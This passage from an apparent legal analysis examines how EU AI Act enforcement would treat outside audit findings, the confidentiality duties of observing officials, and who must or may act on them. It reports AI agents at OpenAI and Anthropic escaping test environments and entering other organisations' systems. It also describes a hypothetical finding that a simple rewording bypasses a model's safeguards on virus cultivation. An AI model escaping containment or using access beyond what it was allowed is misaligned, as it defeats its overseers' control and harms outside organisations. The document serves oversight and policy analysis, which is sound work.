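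Observing audits would also strain a small staff. In the Dublin pilot, two AI Office officials each spend about six days on site, or 12 working days in total. If 30 models a year each needed outside tests for the Code's four main risks, watching all 120 tests at the same rate would take 1,440 working days. That would occupy about seven full-time officials out of the roughly 40 who deal with the most advanced models. It would be a poor use of people who could be running the Commission's own evaluations.

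Watching ten tests a year would take only 120 days, a little over half of one official's working year, plus travel and preparation. The Office could pick tests that might determine whether a developer releases a model, or tests run by evaluators whose work it doesn't know. At that scale, observation is probably worth trying, as long as the Office sets a date for deciding whether to move on to back-checks or stop. Without a date, it could easily still be observing in ten years, as the EU is in the medical device programme.

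## From an audit finding to a legal decision

Only the Commission can make a legal decision against the provider of a general-purpose model. Even if an official watches Kestrel test a model, the finding must reach the AI Office before it can lead to a decision. It can get there in several ways, but none of them requires the Office to open an investigation.

| Path | Who starts it | What the AI Office must do |
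|---|---|---|
| Model report | The provider, under the Code of Practice | Nothing specific; the release doesn't wait for its approval |
| Request for documents | The Commission | Give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Panel alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Decide within two weeks whether to use its powers |
| Complaint | A company that builds on the model | Hear the company before closing proceedings that its complaint started |
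| Whistleblower report | Someone who learned of the problem at work | Keep the person's identity confidential |
| Observation | An authority that watched the audit | Nothing |

### How a finding reaches the AI Office

Most findings will probably arrive in the model report, since signatories of the Code include their evaluators' reports where confidentiality agreements allow. Martino Lena points out that the Code specifies the stages at which providers must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant. A provider could write that Kestrel "identified areas for improvement", and a busy official might not realise that one of those areas was the model's help with growing a virus.

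The Commission can then formally request Kestrel's full report from the provider. The scientific panel can also prompt such a request. Under the European Commission's rules for the panel, the member in charge of a task can ask for a provider's documents if a third of the members agree (currently 20 of 60). The Office has two weeks to answer and must explain a refusal. If it agrees, only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task can read the documents.

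#### Alerts from the scientific panel

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. This is a lower standard than the "serious and substantiated concern" the Commission needs before it can request measures to reduce a risk. The voting requirement is harder to meet than the suspicion standard, because at least 31 of the 60 members must support the alert.

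Once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to use its powers or close the alert. It can ask for more information before the two weeks start. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers, but it doesn't have to. The article prevails over the Act's preamble, part of which is copied in Mishcon's *Recital 163* and describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", as if these were automatic. If the Office acts, three panel members advise it on the measures.

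The panel also has to learn about the finding, and it can't compel Kestrel to share anything. A panel member who works for an evaluator may know of a worrying result, but the evaluator's contract may forbid sharing it. The panel can hold a hearing if three members ask for one, and Kestrel could speak there. However, the Commission publishes the hearing's participants and conclusions, so Kestrel could hardly discuss a developer's secrets.

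#### Complaints, whistleblowers and publication

Article 89 of the AI Act gives companies that build on a model the right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. The European Commission does not have to open proceedings in response. If it opens them because of a complaint and later wants to close them, its 2026 procedural rules require it to let the complainant comment first.

Kestrel doesn't build anything on the model, so it has no such right. It could use the AI Office's general complaint tool, which Mätzler mentions alongside separate channels for whistleblowers and downstream providers. It could also complain to a national market surveillance authority, as anyone can under Article 85, but that authority would have to ask the Commission to act on the model.

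An employee of the developer who has read Kestrel's report can send it to the AI Office anonymously. According to Pimlico's summary of the Office's announcement, the Office can ask follow-up questions through an anonymous inbox. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

The Directive covers contractors' staff as well as employees. It also overrides confidentiality clauses if the person reporting had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Kestrel's virologist may therefore be free to report something that Kestrel has promised to keep secret. But the virologist would have to point to a breach of the law, which is harder than pointing to a danger, and the Directive gives little protection to an evaluator's employee in California.

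Kestrel can publish its finding if its contract allows. The AI Office can act on a public report without waiting for an alert or complaint. This is probably the fastest path for a finding that contains no secrets.

### What a favourable audit does for the provider

Suppose Kestrel finds nothing wrong, the developer releases the model, and a university later shows that it gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus. The developer can't answer the Commission by pointing to Kestrel's report. Article 55 requires the provider itself to assess and reduce systemic risks, and nothing in the Act transfers this duty to an auditor or gives a provider immunity for passing an audit. Passing an audit also doesn't create the presumption of conformity that complying with a harmonised standard does.

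The report could still help the developer avoid a fine, because fining an infringement requires intent or negligence. A developer that hired a competent evaluator, gave it enough time and access, and fixed what it found has a good argument that it was not negligent. The argument is much weaker if the developer gave Kestrel only four days or changed the model after the tests.

A developer might also argue that an AI Office official watched the tests and raised no objection. This argument should usually fail, because EU courts protect reliance on an authority only when that authority has given precise and unconditional assurances.

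A provider comes closest to real protection when the Commission accepts its binding commitments or closes the case. Even then, the Commission can reopen proceedings it closed on the basis of incomplete or misleading information, which could include a favorable audit of the wrong version of a model.

### What an unfavourable audit does

A bad result is not in itself an infringement, because Kestrel could be wrong or the developer could fix the problem before release. Kestrel's report gives the Commission a reason to start its own evaluation and identifies what to examine, but it can't replace that evaluation.

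The report mainly serves as legal evidence of what the developer knew and when. If Kestrel emails its findings on 1 March and the developer releases the model unchanged on 15 March, the developer can't later claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem. This would make it easier for the Commission to show that the developer acted intentionally, or at least negligently.

A developer's own tests can have the same effect. As Martino Lena notes, OpenAI reported in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further decline in monitoring. The document proves that OpenAI knew about the weakness, but also that it considered it and gave reasons for going ahead. The Commission could disagree with those reasons,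 but a provider that gives them is in a better position than one that ignored a bad result.

This gives developers an incentive not to hire Kestrel, because then they never receive a damaging report from it. Avoiding the audit would be risky, since negligence is enough for a fine and Article 55 requires state-of-the-art testing. A subtler tactic is to ask for bad news by phone and only a polished version in writing. Evaluators should therefore insist on sending serious findings in a dated document.

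### What an observing authority may pass on

An official who watches an audit may learn of a serious flaw before anyone else outside the developer and the evaluator. What the official may do with that knowledge depends on the Act's confidentiality rule, the agreement with the developer and the authority's own duties. The law is much clearer on the confidentiality rule than on the agreement or the duties.

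#### The confidentiality rule

Authorities must respect the confidentiality of information they obtain "in carrying out their tasks and activities", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 78*. The rule protects trade secrets and source code, so officials can't tell a journalist or a competitor how a developer trains its models. It also protects the effective implementation of the Act, including investigations and audits, which suggests that legislators didn't intend confidentiality to shield companies from enforcement.

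Under Article 78(4), the confidentiality rules do not affect authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. A Danish official can therefore tell the AI Office what Kestrel found without breaking Article 78. Sharing it with the UK AI Security Institute would be harder, because the Act allows exchanges with non-EU regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, and the Institute is not a regulator.

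Authorities must also delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for, as Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* shows. If the purpose stated in the observation agreement is to train officials, authorities may have to destroy their notes long before the Commission needs them as evidence. It would be sensible to list detecting serious risks as a purpose too.

#### The agreement with the developer

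An agreement could be stricter than Article 78 and forbid officials from telling anyone what they saw. The Act doesn't say whether such a clause would be valid. A public authority generally can't give up its legal powers by contract, so a promise never to request a document would probably have no legal force. A promise to leave copies in the room is easier to defend, because the developer would not have let the officials in without it.

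The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in a 1992 competition case about Spanish banks. Spain's competition authority wanted to use information that the European Commission had collected from the banks. The court ruled that the authority could not use the information as evidence, but did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could take it into account when deciding whether to open its own investigation.

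If the same reasoning applies to AI audits, an official's notes could justify a formal request to the developer, and the Commission would then rely on the documents it received. The Dublin agreement works roughly this way for everything except signs of a serious risk. The analogy isn't perfect, since the banks had to answer the Commission, whereas the developer invited the observers. If anything, that difference strengthens the developer's claim that its agreement should count.

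The Commission might still want to use the notes themselves. Under its procedural rules, the provider normally cannot see authorities' internal documents, but the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. Observers should therefore write their notes knowing that the developer's lawyers may one day read them.

#### The authority's own duty to act

A national authority has a duty to evaluate dangerous AI systems, but not models. It may ask the Commission to examine a model, though the Act does not require it to.

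The EU treaties require member states to help the EU's institutions carry out their work. A lawyer could argue that an authority breaches this duty by not reporting a grave danger, but the duty is too general to specify whom an official should call or when. The Act also doesn't require the AI Office to act on what its own observers see. Legislators evidently did not have observers in mind, so anyone who wants a duty to report serious findings has to write it into the agreement.

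### The first real test: OpenAI and Anthropic

In summer 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. The companies disclosed the incidents and voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Stanciuc reported, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected EU-based organisations.

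Commissioner Virkkunen met the scientific panel on 9 October at its special meeting on incidents of this kind. The panel's members were worried about poor security at leading developers and thought that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article. If many incidents do go unreported, the Commission needs whistleblowers and outside evaluators more than this case suggests, because the companies here admitted what had happened.

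By 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission can request documents or evaluate a model without opening proceedings, so opening them would mainly mean that it was considering a fine. It would not mean that either company had broken the law.

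#### Does the Act cover a model before release?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows that the July 2026 amendments left this exclusion in place. The exclusion hardly fits a model that a company is testing in order to sell.

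Article 2(8) gives the companies a better argument, because it excludes research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. He thought it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service.

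The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to gather data. Although these agents were operating on the internet, nobody intended them to break into other companies, so this exception probably doesn't help the Commission.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident also affected customers in the EU.

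The comparison is a good argument for a law on escapes, but a weaker argument that the AI Act is that law. A laboratory that leaks a virus has usually broken rules on how to run a laboratory, whereas Article 2(8) exempts the testing stage from the Act's rules. Affecting the EU market also isn't the same as placing a model on it.

The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which covers systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. To argue that the Act never applies before release, the companies would have to explain why legislators mentioned development.

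They could reply that a provider must consider at release anything that went wrong during development. This seems the best reading, because it gives both provisions an effect. An escape during testing would not by itself be an infringement. But once the company placed the model on the EU market, the Commission could ask it what it had learned from the escape and what it had changed. Like an unfavourable audit, the incident would then be proof that the company knew about a risk.

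This reading leaves a gap for a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission already holds that the most capable models are not exempt when used this way, but a developer could contest that in court. Whatever the Commission decides about OpenAI and Anthropic, the losing side has good reasons to take the question to court.

Whether the Act covers testing before release also matters for officials who observe audits. If it doesn't, an official at a pre-release audit may not be carrying out a task under the Act, and Article 78 may not protect what the official learns. General rules on professional secrecy would still bind Commission staff, but the developer would depend more on its agreement.

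### Example: a serious flaw two weeks before release

Suppose the developer in the Dublin pilot has signed the Code and plans to release its model in the EU on 15 March 2027. The AI Office can't spare anyone, so the Danish official observes the tests alone, under the same observation agreement. On 1 March, Kestrel tests the version that customers will get, with all its safeguards. It finds that a simple rewording gets past the safeguards, and that in 60 of 100 attempts the model then correctly plans a difficult step in growing a virus.

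| | Must | May |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | Report the result to the developer, under its contract | Publish if the contract allows; use the complaint tool |
| Developer | Assess the risk again; explain in its model report how Kestrel's result affected its decision | Fix the flaw, delay the release, or go ahead if it can justify calling the risk acceptable |
| Danish official | Keep trade secrets; leave the testing to Kestrel | Warn the AI Office about a serious risk |
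| Scientific panel | Nothing | Send an alert if 31 members agree |
| AI Office | Nothing, unless the panel sends an alert | Talk to the developer, request documents, or consult the AI Board and evaluate the model |

The "must" entries for the developer come from the Code, which is voluntary. If the developer decides the risk is unacceptable, it has ten business days to add safeguards and assess the model again, but the Code describes twenty as appropriate for most outside tests alone. The developer should postpone the release unless a shorter retest of the new safeguards would be convincing.

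If the Danish official calls the AI Office on 2 March, the Office can contact the developer the same day. Otherwise, the Office might not read Kestrel's report until early April, because the full model report can arrive up to 15 business days after release. The official's presence could give the Office about a month's extra warning.

A panel alert would probably come too late. Even if a majority voted for one by 8 March, the Office's two-week period would end on 22 March, a week after the release.

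The Commission also has no obvious way to forbid the release. Interim measures require an apparent infringement, and before 15 March the developer can reply that it is still testing and has not infringed anything. This is a serious weakness, because the power to keep a model off the market is most useful before anyone can buy it. The Commission could rely on the word "development" in Article 55, but it would be safer to tell the developer that it will investigate on 15 March if the flaw is still there.

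If the developer released the model unchanged anyway, its duty to reduce systemic risks would then clearly apply, and Kestrel's dated report would show that the developer knew about the flaw two weeks before the release. The Danish official's notes could confirm who was in the room when Kestrel explained the result. The Commission would still have to evaluate the model before requesting measures to reduce the risk, but could request a restriction or withdrawal sooner if it could show this was necessary.

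The Danish authority's duties also change on release day. If a Danish start-up puts the new model into its laboratory software and the safeguards fail there too, the authority has sufficient reason to think the software endangers health and must evaluate it. On 1 March its official was free to say nothing, and the AI Act would not have penalised the authority for that silence.
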